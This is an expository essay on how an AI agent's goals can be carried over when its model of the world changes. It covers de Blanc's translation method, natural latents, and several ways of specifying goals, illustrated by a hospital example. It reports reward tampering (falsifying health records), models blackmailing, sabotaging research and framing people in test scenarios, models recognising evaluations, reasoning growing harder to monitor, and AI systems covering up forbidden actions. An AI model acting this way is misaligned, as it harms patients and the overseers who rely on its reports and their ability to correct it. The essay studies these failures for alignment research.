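In the first row, the new model only refines the old one. Let φ be the function that takes each new category to the old category that contains it. The translated utility function is U∘φ, which gives each new category t the utility U(φ(t)). The robot keeps all its existing preferences, but it is indifferent between the two spotted species because U∘φ gives them equal utility, even if one is endangered and the other is a pest. Dietrich's rules for growing awareness would allow any utilities for the two species, and the designers might not want them to be equal.

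In the second row, the new model merges two old categories, so the robot has to average their utilities, which makes its goal depend on its beliefs. A robot that has mostly seen spotted frogs will give up more to save a frog than one that has seen equal numbers of each kind, although both started with the same utility function.

The genetic species in the third row cut across the old categories. No function from new categories to old ones is exact, because each species includes frogs of both kinds. The robot can still take an average,

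U(t) = Σ P(s|t) · U(s),

where the sum runs over the old categories s, and P(s|t) is the proportion of t that belonged to s. But neither model contains these proportions. To work them out, the robot needs a larger model that includes both species and markings, and if it has one, it could keep using it. The larger model refines the old one, so the utilities would then carry over exactly.

The agent can't use this solution if it concludes that the old states never existed. If there are no classical atoms, no quantum state contains them, so the agent has nothing to average.

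### De Blanc's method

De Blanc looks for a substitute for the missing proportions in the structure of the two models. The method applies to finite state models, whose states the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of the new state given the previous one. A matrix A holds the probabilities of the readings, which depend only on the new state. The old model (T₀ and A₀) and the new one (T₁ and A₁) must have the same actions and the same possible readings.

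1. Let φ give each new state a probability distribution over old states, and let ψ give each old state a distribution over new states. De Blanc writes φ⁻¹ for ψ, although neither has to undo the other exactly.
2. Use the old model to predict what the new one predicts. Translate a new state into old states with φ, apply the action in the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. The combined matrix ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ.
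3. Compare the sensor readings. A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ should be close to A₀.
4. Adjust φ and ψ to make the total error as small as possible, and use U∘φ as the new utility function. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

The second step replaces bisimulation, an exact test for merging states, with a measure of how nearly two models can simulate each other. De Blanc measures each error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is

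D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i) ÷ q(i)).

It is zero if the two are the same and infinite if q gives no probability to something that p allows. For a matrix, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The quantity to minimise is

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words. The printed formula includes an extra factor in each term, so the matrix sizes don't match and the matrices can't be multiplied.

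### The corridor with an extra location

In de Blanc's only example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc searched for φ and ψ with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and makes small changes that reduce the error. The program found several local optima, solutions that no small change would improve. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

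| New location | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new middle location has no counterpart in the old model, so φ divides it almost equally between the two old locations in the middle. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the new ones, given by U∘φ, are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

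De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this fails for the new middle location, which returns to itself only 28 per cent of the time and goes to each of its neighbours more often. The ends do nearly return to themselves, and the two old locations between them do so about 85 per cent of the time. Translation also introduces errors into predictions. An agent that moves right from new location 3 certainly arrives at new location 4. The prediction by way of the old corridor gives new location 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36, where 0.715 is the chance that ψ takes old location 3 to new location 4, and gives the right end 0.50. The error for this move is −log 0.36, or about 1.02.

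The agent's goal in this example is also unusually easy to translate, because the right end produces a sensor reading that no other location does. If φ assigned zero probability to new location 5 being old location 4, it would rule out the reading the agent gets there, and the error would be infinite. The example therefore doesn't show how well the method works for goals the agent cannot observe directly.

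If the goal had been to stand at old location 3, the translated utilities would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent would go to new location 4. That is correct if the designers meant "one step from the right end" but wrong if they meant "third from the left". Both descriptions fit the same location in the short corridor, but they fit different locations in the long one. A utility function that assigns a number to each location cannot record which description the designers had in mind. De Blanc acknowledges a milder version of this problem in the original example, where the agent might conceivably stop one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected.

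De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also does not cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors or motors change. De Blanc imagines a programmer defining utility on one model and having a program translate it to many alternatives before turning the agent on.

Later work on similar models suggests that a good translation may not exist. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies machines with hidden states, inputs and outputs. An exact homomorphism maps each state of one machine to a state of another in a way that preserves the probabilities of the next state and output. In one example, a machine with four states behaves exactly like a machine with two, and a homomorphism merges the four in pairs. If a utility function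 assigned value to only one state in a pair, its designer would again have to average the two states' values. Cifuentes proves that some machines with the same behaviour do not even have an approximate homomorphism between them, so two agents could make the same predictions and still have no good way to match their states.

The results are better for more restricted machines. In linear machines, the states are vectors and the usual limits on probabilities do not apply. If two linear machines behave almost identically and neither is larger than necessary, both have approximate maps to a common machine, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Cifuentes proves something similar for predictive machines, whose next state depends only on the last state, the input and the output. These guarantees concern a model's structure and apply only if an agent's model has one of these forms.

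### Agents that never change their ontology

A standard Bayesian agent would never have de Blanc's problem. Its prior probabilities and its utility function cover the same fixed set of hypotheses, and evidence only moves probability among them. If none of the hypotheses fits the evidence well, the agent's predictions get worse. If the hypotheses are flexible enough, the agent explains the evidence in its original terms. The utility function still applies in either case, so an ontological crisis can happen only to an agent that can replace its hypotheses.

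This objection is right about the agent, but its goal may still differ from what the designers wanted. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains how with the example of an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define, since each of its carbon atoms bonds to four others. The article sets aside practical difficulties by assuming the agent has virtually unlimited computing power.

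Arbital's discussion starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensor readings and rewards. A program that predicts a webcam's readings may contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that model. Arbital therefore describes a variant, "AIXI-atomic", that considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms. This agent can count the carbon atoms with the right bonds in every universe it considers, so its goal is always well defined.

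But real experiments show the effects of nuclear and quantum physics. The simplest explanation that uses only classical atoms is that an enormous computer simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent would accept this explanation and try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. It is not clear how it would do this, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our world.

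The agent would make the same choices if it believed in quantum physics but considered all quantum universes equally good. By the sure-thing principle, a universe that is equally good whatever the agent does has no influence on its choices, just like a universe with zero probability. If the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the universe is quantum but values all such universes equally, its choices depend entirely on the remaining 0.1 per cent. As with Jones's bets on the weather, an observer who saw only the choices could not distinguish strange beliefs from a strange goal.

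### Finding the old goal in the new model

Arbital distinguishes two difficulties. The first is that the designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Carbon atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, but physicists might one day discover something more fundamental than quarks. The second is that the designers may know what diamonds are but be unable to find them in the agent's model. This difficulty would probably arise earlier, because realistic agents do not model aeroplanes atom by atom. They think about wings when they study flight and about atoms when they study chemistry, and they may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before they discover new physics.

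One proposal is to search each new model for something that fits a description. For carbon, this could be an object made of six parts of one kind, six of a second and six of a third, linked to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. But the description also applies to cases the AI's designers may never have considered. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has eight neutrons, so a search for exactly six would exclude it. Arbital compares this to the question of how much chimpanzees matter. Someone who has always valued people as wholes, and then learns that minds have parts, has to decide how much to value a creature with some of those parts. In cases like these, choosing a translation requires a value judgement.

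A commenter on Arbital's article thinks the diamond example creates much of the problem, because diamond is so easy to define that we are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it. Almost everyone agrees that this approach would fail for realistic goals. An agent that had learned what "programmer" means could use the same learning method again after its model of physics changed, or it could update its idea of what the word refers to along with its other beliefs. The commenter accepts that it is hard to make an agent care about things in the outside world but considers this a strange way to describe the difficulty. The criticism applies to goals that designers write by hand in terms of one model. It is weaker against the carbon-14 question, because the examples that taught an agent a word may not settle whether the word covers a new case.

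### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value the new thing as we valued the old one.

The article imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake, and who then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that heat does not exist and that nothing they valued was real, or they could accept that heat had always been this motion and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters. The second response rescues the utility function. It may take effort, because thinking about particles does not naturally produce the feelings that thinking about warmth does.

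Consistency does not require an agent to rescue its utility function. Once an agent learns that heat is moving particles, it can consistently stop valuing heat or value the moving particles, and neither choice gives it a reason to switch to the other. Arbital presents the rule as a claim about what confused people should do, based on the intuition that it makes little sense to end up valuing nothing. This is hard to dispute in the case of heat, where the old and new descriptions match almost perfectly.

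In a harder variation, people regard the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable thing, then learn from physics that the two are different. By default both keep their value, like the two species of spotted frog. But people might instead decide that they had only ever cared about one.

In the other variation, people believe that heat is a fluid called caloric and develop a theory that this fluid makes warmth good. Scientists then discover that no such fluid exists. The people could look for the most similar thing that does exist, perhaps electricity, but Arbital describes it as more appealing to return to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and attach those to moving particles. Someone who believes in private property need not go back in this way after learning that property is made of atoms, because the belief never depended on a mistake about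 physics. Arbital leaves open how many of a person's explicit moral theories a rescue should preserve.

De Blanc's method would probably avoid electricity as well. It matches states by how they behave and what the agent's sensors show, and moving particles produce the readings that caloric was supposed to explain. But it cannot use the original reason for valuing a state, because the agent has only a number for each state. People can use that reason because they like warmth independently of their theory of it. An artificial agent would need some record of why its designers valued a state, such as the examples they used. Translating beliefs also requires a record of the reasons behind them, as Mahtani's coin example showed.

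### Natural latents

Moving particles could replace caloric because both explained the same observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives exact conditions under which a concept from one model must also be available in another.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about at least two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities in its model that it does not observe directly. Alice wants her latent variable Λ to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. The theorem requires two conditions:

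- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Bob's latent variable must also meet this condition.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Two distant regions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either. Once we know it, the exact positions of the molecules in one region give us almost no information about those in the other.

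It is easy to see why this works in the exact case. Alice's Λ can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the value of Bob's variable. If Λ could still vary at that point, we could learn something about X₂ from X₁, so they wouldn't be independent. Λ must therefore be a function of Bob's variable.

The conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in this case, X₁ must determine it. The same argument with X₂ as Bob's latent variable shows that X₂ must determine it too.

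Suppose Alice's variable combines the temperature with the position of one molecule in the first region. The two regions are still independent given this variable, but the second region reveals nothing about that molecule. If Bob's model includes only the temperature, a goal that depends only on temperature can be translated into it, but a goal about the molecule can't. If Alice's variable Λ equals f(Λ′), where Λ′ is Bob's variable, the translated utility is U(f(Λ′)), the same construction as U∘φ.

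The theorem allows for approximation, with errors measured in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty). Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Carol tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. The second batch nearly determines the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that the bias, or any other variable that explains what the batches have in common, determines that majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

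Nearly all of that average uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. For these coins the uncertainty is about one bit, so the translation gives almost no information about them. If the plans of an agent acting on its translated goal made such cases common, a translation that had been good on average would become unreliable.

### What the theorem covers

The models need to make the same predictions only about the observations in question, so they can meet this requirement even in an ontological crisis, where the agent has usually changed models because the old one predicted something wrongly. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists can protect a concept against future theories by basing it on parts of the world that the present theory already predicts correctly. This helps with de Blanc's first example, because classical and quantum physics disagree about atoms but agree closely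 about how warm a room will feel in two different places. A goal about the room's temperature could therefore survive the change, although a goal about classical atoms might not.

Some variables that matter to people are not natural latents. Any piece of a crystal shows whether the whole crystal is diamond, so "this crystal is diamond" seems to meet both conditions approximately for two pieces of the same crystal. The total amount of diamond in the universe does not meet them, because no single region reveals it. An agent that wants to maximise the total would have to translate many local facts and add them up. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the same quantity and are independent once that quantity is known.

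The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. If Bob is a neural network, Alice's designers would have to find the right function of its internal activity, which is the second difficulty Arbital describes.

### Evidence and tests

*Natural Latents* contains proofs and examples but no experiments. Wentworth and Lorell point to indirect evidence that different minds form similar concepts. Babies learn words from a few examples, researchers find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and parts of different networks can often be combined.

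*SharedSAE* (2026) adds to this evidence. The researchers built one dictionary of features (recurring patterns of internal activity) for four language models. They examined 90 of these features and found that 88 could be given a single label that fitted all four models. Artificially increasing the same feature also moved every model towards the same concept. This suggests that the models share many concepts. However, the training method rewards features that help reconstruct the activity of several models, and the experiment did not test for mediation or redundancy. The researchers also warn that two models may recognise the same concept but use it differently.

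*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post on Wentworth and Lorell's work, describes a more direct test, which is to search a dataset for three variables such that any two are independent given the third. Any one of them is then a "stochastic" natural latent for the other two, X₁ and X₂. This condition is weaker than redundancy, because X₁ alone has to reveal only as much about the latent variable as X₁ and X₂ do together, and that may leave it uncertain. The post claimed to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one, meaning one that each observation nearly determines, with errors at most about nine times as large.

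That proof contained an invalid step. Lorell's *Redux* (2026) gives a new proof, verified in the proof checker Lean, that the total error of the deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. Others soon reduced this constant to 96, and numerical experiments suggest that the true value is around 2. A smaller constant makes the test more useful. With a constant of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is close to the 1 bit of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. With a constant of 2, the bound would be 0.02 bits.

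## Specifying goals for AI agents whose concepts change

A natural latent can carry a goal from one model to another only if the goal depends on that variable. The way designers give the agent its goal determines whether it does. They can define the goal over sensor readings, a model they wrote themselves, people's judgements, or words. They can also leave the agent unsure of its goal and let it ask.

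Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to plan treatments and gives it the goal "keep the patients healthy". The agent's designers thought of patients as either healthy or ill, because in their experience people with normal test results could also dress themselves and climb the stairs. The agent later learns to distinguish clinical health (normal test results) from functional health (the ability to do everyday tasks). It also finds a drug that brings nearly everyone's test results to normal but leaves many patients too tired to go out.

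| How designers give the goal | What the goal refers to | After the agent distinguishes two kinds of health |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | sensor readings | the goal is unchanged, but the agent can fake the readings |
| Hand-written utilities | states of the designers' model | functional health counts for nothing |
| Learned from judgements | things in people's own models | several versions of the goal fit the examples |
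| Written instructions | the meanings of words | the result depends on how the agent reads "healthy" |
| Uncertainty and questions | a list of candidate goals | the agent asks, but its list may omit the right goal |

### Rewards for sensor readings

The hospital could reward the agent whenever its monitors and records show a healthy patient. As de Blanc points out, the set of possible sensor readings stays the same when an agent replaces its model, so a goal that refers only to readings needs no translation. AIXI, which maximises the readings on a reward channel, could move from classical to quantum physics without reinterpreting its goal. The hospital agent likewise receives the same reward for a "normal" reading before and after it distinguishes two kinds of health.

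But the reward is the same for a healthy patient and for a false record of health. Suppose honest treatment produces normal readings for 80 per cent of patients, and altering the database produces them for everyone. At one unit per normal reading, treatment earns an average of 0.8 per patient and tampering earns 1. An agent that has a single variable for "the patient is healthy and the record shows it" cannot plan to change the record without changing the patient's health. Once it refines its model to represent the two separately, it can plan to do so, and tampering scores higher under its unchanged goal.

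For this reason de Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory. Designers care about changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy, which the agent may try to manipulate. Better security would make tampering harder, but it would have to keep working as the agent became more capable. The goal also depends on the sensors staying the same. If the hospital buys new monitors, someone has to solve a small translation problem by deciding which of the new readings count as normal.

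### Utilities written over a model

The designers could instead assign utilities to a patient's condition in the agent's model, with 1 for healthy and 0 for ill. Altering the records would then not increase the agent's utility, because the agent would know that the patient was still ill.

The problem arises when the agent discovers functional health. If "healthy" in the designers' model meant normal test results, the translated utility function assigns 1 to every patient with normal results, including those who can no longer leave the house. Suppose the new drug raises the share of patients with normal results from 80 to 81 per cent and confines half of them to their homes. The agent will prescribe it to everyone, because its utility function leaves out functional health. It would give up any amount of functional health for a slight gain in clinical health.

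De Blanc briefly suggests giving the agent one model from the start but stating utilities for only some of the model's states, and having the agent work out the rest. The designers could assign 1 to an ordinary recovery and 0 to an ordinary illness, and leave the tired patient with normal results blank. The agent would then not mistake an oversight for an instruction. But it would need a way to fill in the blanks, as would an agent that learns its goal from examples.

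### What people's judgements are about

Many developers train agents on human judgements, by showing people several results and asking which they prefer. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that it is hard even to say what such an agent should be learning. People don't value what they see, or their own estimates of how things are going. They value things in their model of the world that they infer from what they see, such as whether a stranger is happy. If H is a person's model and L stands for its latent variables, the person chooses the act a that maximises

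E_H[u(L) | a],

the expected utility of L according to H. An agent with a different model has to find out which of its own variables correspond to L, if any do.

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person would rank a world with a genocide very low if they knew about it, but they will rarely be able to tell from a few pictures. The AI may conclude that people mainly want mass graves kept out of the news. Similarly, if patients' relatives see only discharge letters, they will prefer the wards whose letters do not mention exhaustion, and the hospital agent can satisfy them by leaving exhaustion out of the letters.

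The agent could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures of the results. People would then have to predict what each action would do, using a model that may be inaccurate. Some actions may not fit their model at all. For example, premodern people could not have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering.

Watching what people do also has limits, because someone may care about people whom their choices never affect, and then no choice can reveal it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the task of predicting the rest of a person's values from a limited sample of behaviour. The paper argues that the structure of human values makes this task easier, because some values generate others. For example, a patient who wants to walk so that she can visit her sister would probably welcome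 a wheelchair, even if nobody has ever seen her choose one.

Some of the things people value may have no counterpart in a better model. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but the AI's own model contains no ghosts. Trees are easier, because even an alien would probably notice that examining one tree gives information about others, which is roughly the redundancy condition for natural latents. Health seems to lie in between. Most of the patterns doctors call illness would appear in any good model of the body, but how tired a healthy person can be depends partly on what people want to do with their day.

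### When the examples fit several goals

Even if the agent finds the right variables, past judgements may not settle what it should do with them. Suppose its training examples include only patients who were healthy in both ways or in neither. Three simple rules fit all of them:

| Rule | Healthy in both ways | Ill in both ways | Normal results, housebound | Abnormal results, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
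| Reward clinical health | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward functional health | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward the average | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Some AI safety researchers use the term "model splintering" for what happens when a goal that was clear in an agent's old model has several natural extensions in the new one, and these give different answers in cases that could occur. The word "natural" is vague, but without it every goal would splinter every time the model changed, because one could always invent a rule such as "reward the health of every patient except the one in bed 12". New detail does not always cause splintering. If the agent learns to grade blood pressure on a scale of 200 points instead of as "normal" or "high", and the grades line up with the old categories, the goal's natural extensions all give the same answers as before.

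To notice that its goal is ambiguous, the agent has to compare new cases with its original examples, not with its latest statement of the goal. Suppose it spends a year monitoring patients remotely, using only their test results, and restates its goal as "reward clinical health". When it later learns about functional health, the restated goal applies to the new cases without ambiguity, because it refers only to test results. Each step was reasonable, but the agent has lost the information that the original examples supported functional health equally well.

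An agent that detects splintering can act cautiously or ask for more examples. If the doctors know what they want but never needed to mention it, a few more examples are enough. But they may never have decided how much a longer life is worth if the patient spends it in bed. Their labels would then be guesses, which the agent would treat as their considered view.

### Goals stated in words

A language model has already learned some of what "healthy" means, so designers can write the goal in words. Doctors kept using the word as their models of the body changed, and an agent that learned it from their writing might do the same. Designers can also include their reasons. For example, the goal "Keep the patients healthy, so that they can live as they choose" gives the agent a reason against using the new drug for a patient who wants to go out, even though the goal doesn't mention tiredness.

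Developers now write long documents of this kind, including Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether such documents affect how a model extends its training examples. They took a model already trained on general text, trained it on synthetic documents discussing a specification, and then trained it on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could show different values in new situations, depending on which specification the synthetic documents discussed. This is good evidence that a text can favour one extension over another, which the examples in the table above cannot do.

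The text may still be unclear or inconsistent. When researchers at Anthropic stress-tested model specifications with more than 300,000 queries, they found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. For example, "keep the patients healthy" and "respect the patients' wishes" conflict when a patient refuses treatment, and the hospital's document may not specify which takes priority.

A model can also learn what a document requires without applying it to itself. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and found that their answers differed depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released.

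### Uncertainty about the goal

Instead of settling on one reading, the agent could treat its goal as unknown and people's answers as evidence about it. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the hospital cares about clinical health and a 40 per cent chance that it cares about functional health. It can prescribe the drug or physiotherapy:

| Act | If clinical health matters | If functional health matters | Expected utility |
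|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Physiotherapy | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Ask, then choose | 10 | 9 | 9.6 |

The agent should ask unless the disadvantages of asking exceed 9.6 − 6.8 = 2.8 units. An agent certain that clinical health was the goal would gain nothing by asking and would prescribe the drug. Uncertainty about the goal therefore gives the agent a reason to accept correction, which none of the other methods does by itself.

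If nobody can answer because both kinds of health matter but nobody knows how much, the agent could use the philosopher Isaac Levi's method, as described by London and Mohseni. The agent considers every possible weighting of the two values and rules out acts that do too badly under all of them. It would rule out a low dose that scored 6 for clinical health and 5 for functional health, because under every weighting either the full dose or physiotherapy is better. It then uses another value, such as the patient's convenience, to choose between the remaining acts. London and Mohseni add that thinking harder about a value can change the value itself, not only its weight.

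Changes in concepts cause trouble here too, because the candidate goals are written in terms of some model. If a patient mainly wants relief from pain and the agent's candidates are only clinical and functional health, she can only pick the nearer of the two. The agent may then become confident in a goal she does not have, and stop asking. Adding a catch-all candidate, "something else", would keep the agent from becoming certain, but would have the same drawback as a catch-all state.

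The agent's goal in asking must also be to learn her view of her own health, which is a latent variable in her model, so the pointers problem comes up again. If the agent only wants her to approve its plan, it can word the question to get a yes, and the experiments on framing suggest that this would often work. Asking people seems the best of the five methods when they have a settled view and the agent knows which distinctions to ask about. A written goal that includes reasons could help the agent identify those distinctions, so designers would do well to combine the two methods.

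### Language models have no utility function to inspect

De Blanc's agent has a utility function that a programmer could print out and translate. A language model agent does not, because training adjusts the numbers in its network without specifying a goal explicitly. Further training that changes the model's concepts can also change its behaviour, and there is no separate list of utilities to show whether the goal stayed the same. The utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' answers only summarise observed choices.

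Researchers therefore have to measure stability from the model's behaviour in situations unlike those in its training. A good score may be misleading if the model recognises the test. Reading its written reasoning helps, but is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

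Another method is to change the model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses how Lindsey's team did this to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. The model had scored 0 per cent on tests of misaligned behaviour, partly because it recognised that they were tests.

### How trained goals carry over to new situations

Early experiments used simple agents in video games. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still ran and jumped well, but it was pursuing a goal that had matched the intended one only during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

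Kutasov and colleagues studied something similar in language models. In their tests, Claude 4 models working as agents in a fictional company sometimes pursued their assigned goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Nearly all of the models' training in good behaviour had consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what they had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, because this training did not cover the new situation.

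To test possible remedies, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different sets of examples.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misalignment rate on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that discuss values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
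| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) In the second row, every example showed a model behaving well in a scenario much like the test, yet the rate fell by only a third. The examples in the third row were similar, but the model more often explained the ethical considerations behind its choice. The advice examples in the last row were much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. They still worked as well as 28 times as much text in which the model faced the dilemma itself. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 per cent.

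These results support the idea that an agent needs a record of why its designers valued something, but they do not prove it, because the responses that discussed values may also have been better in other ways. The advice examples also improved the model's results on an independent, automated assessment of its behaviour more than the examples modelled on the tests did. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and it almost never used blackmail in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

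In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the documents resembled the test. In one of the scenarios, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. The available acts and their results were the same, so this looks like a violation of description invariance, but a name can also indicate which character the model is supposed to play.

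OpenAI researchers found broad effects with a different method. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote conversations that test traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and rewarded a model for responding well. These conversations made up 5 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning, while a comparison model got ordinary training instead, with the same computing power. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and helpfulness, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

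Training only on conversations about health still improved the model's results on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The model had learned honesty and caution from medical questions and applied them to programming, which suggests that the training affected something more general than its medical advice.

The traits also seemed to persist after deliberate attempts to remove them. After training to give bad medical advice, a model that had received the trait training saw its score on a test of general misalignment fall by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not. But the second model had skipped this stage of reinforcement learning entirely, so ordinary reinforcement learning may explain some of the difference. Openness to correction, which an agent needs in order to ask people about its goal, remained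 a relative weakness of recent models on the researchers' own tests.

More recent experience is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In July 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog published four case studies of misbehaviour by models from several developers, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older and smaller models than these, and warn that their methods may work less well as models become more capable. Lindsey's judgement seems the better guide to current models, although it rests on a developer's overall experience rather than a controlled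 comparison. The experiments are still useful for comparing training methods.

### Changed concepts and ordinary training errors

In most of these failures, the model's concepts did not change. The game-playing agent could see both the coin and the end of the level, but during training the coin was always at the end. Sonnet 4 also understood what blackmail was. In one typical response, a model wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then argued that its main goal justified it. These are ordinary training errors, and training on examples that separate the right goal from the wrong one, such as levels with the coin in different places, should help.

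If neither the hospital agent nor its designers had ever distinguished clinical from functional health, its mistake is different in kind from the game-playing agent's. The hospital agent's goal gave the right answer in every case that anyone could describe at the time. More examples of the old kind would not help, because none of them would include a patient with normal results who could not leave the house. Someone has to notice the new distinction and decide how much it matters. But if the agent always had data on how far patients could walk, and training led it to ignore that data, it made the same kind of mistake as the game-playing agent.

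Tampering with a reward signal combines the two. The designers made an ordinary error when they rewarded readings instead of health, but the error may have no effect until the agent learns that the readings can differ from actual health.

The experiments on language models show that a goal can carry over to unfamiliar situations, and that explanations help. But they provide only indirect evidence about changes of concept, because the models already understood honesty, blackmail and fraud. A more direct test would first train a model to keep fictional patients healthy, using cases in which two kinds of health always go together. Researchers would then give the model documents that distinguish the two kinds, and offer it a treatment that improves one but worsens the other. They could run the test with and without an explanation of why health matters, and see whether the model extends its goal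 as its designers would, chooses one kind of health arbitrarily, or asks what to do.
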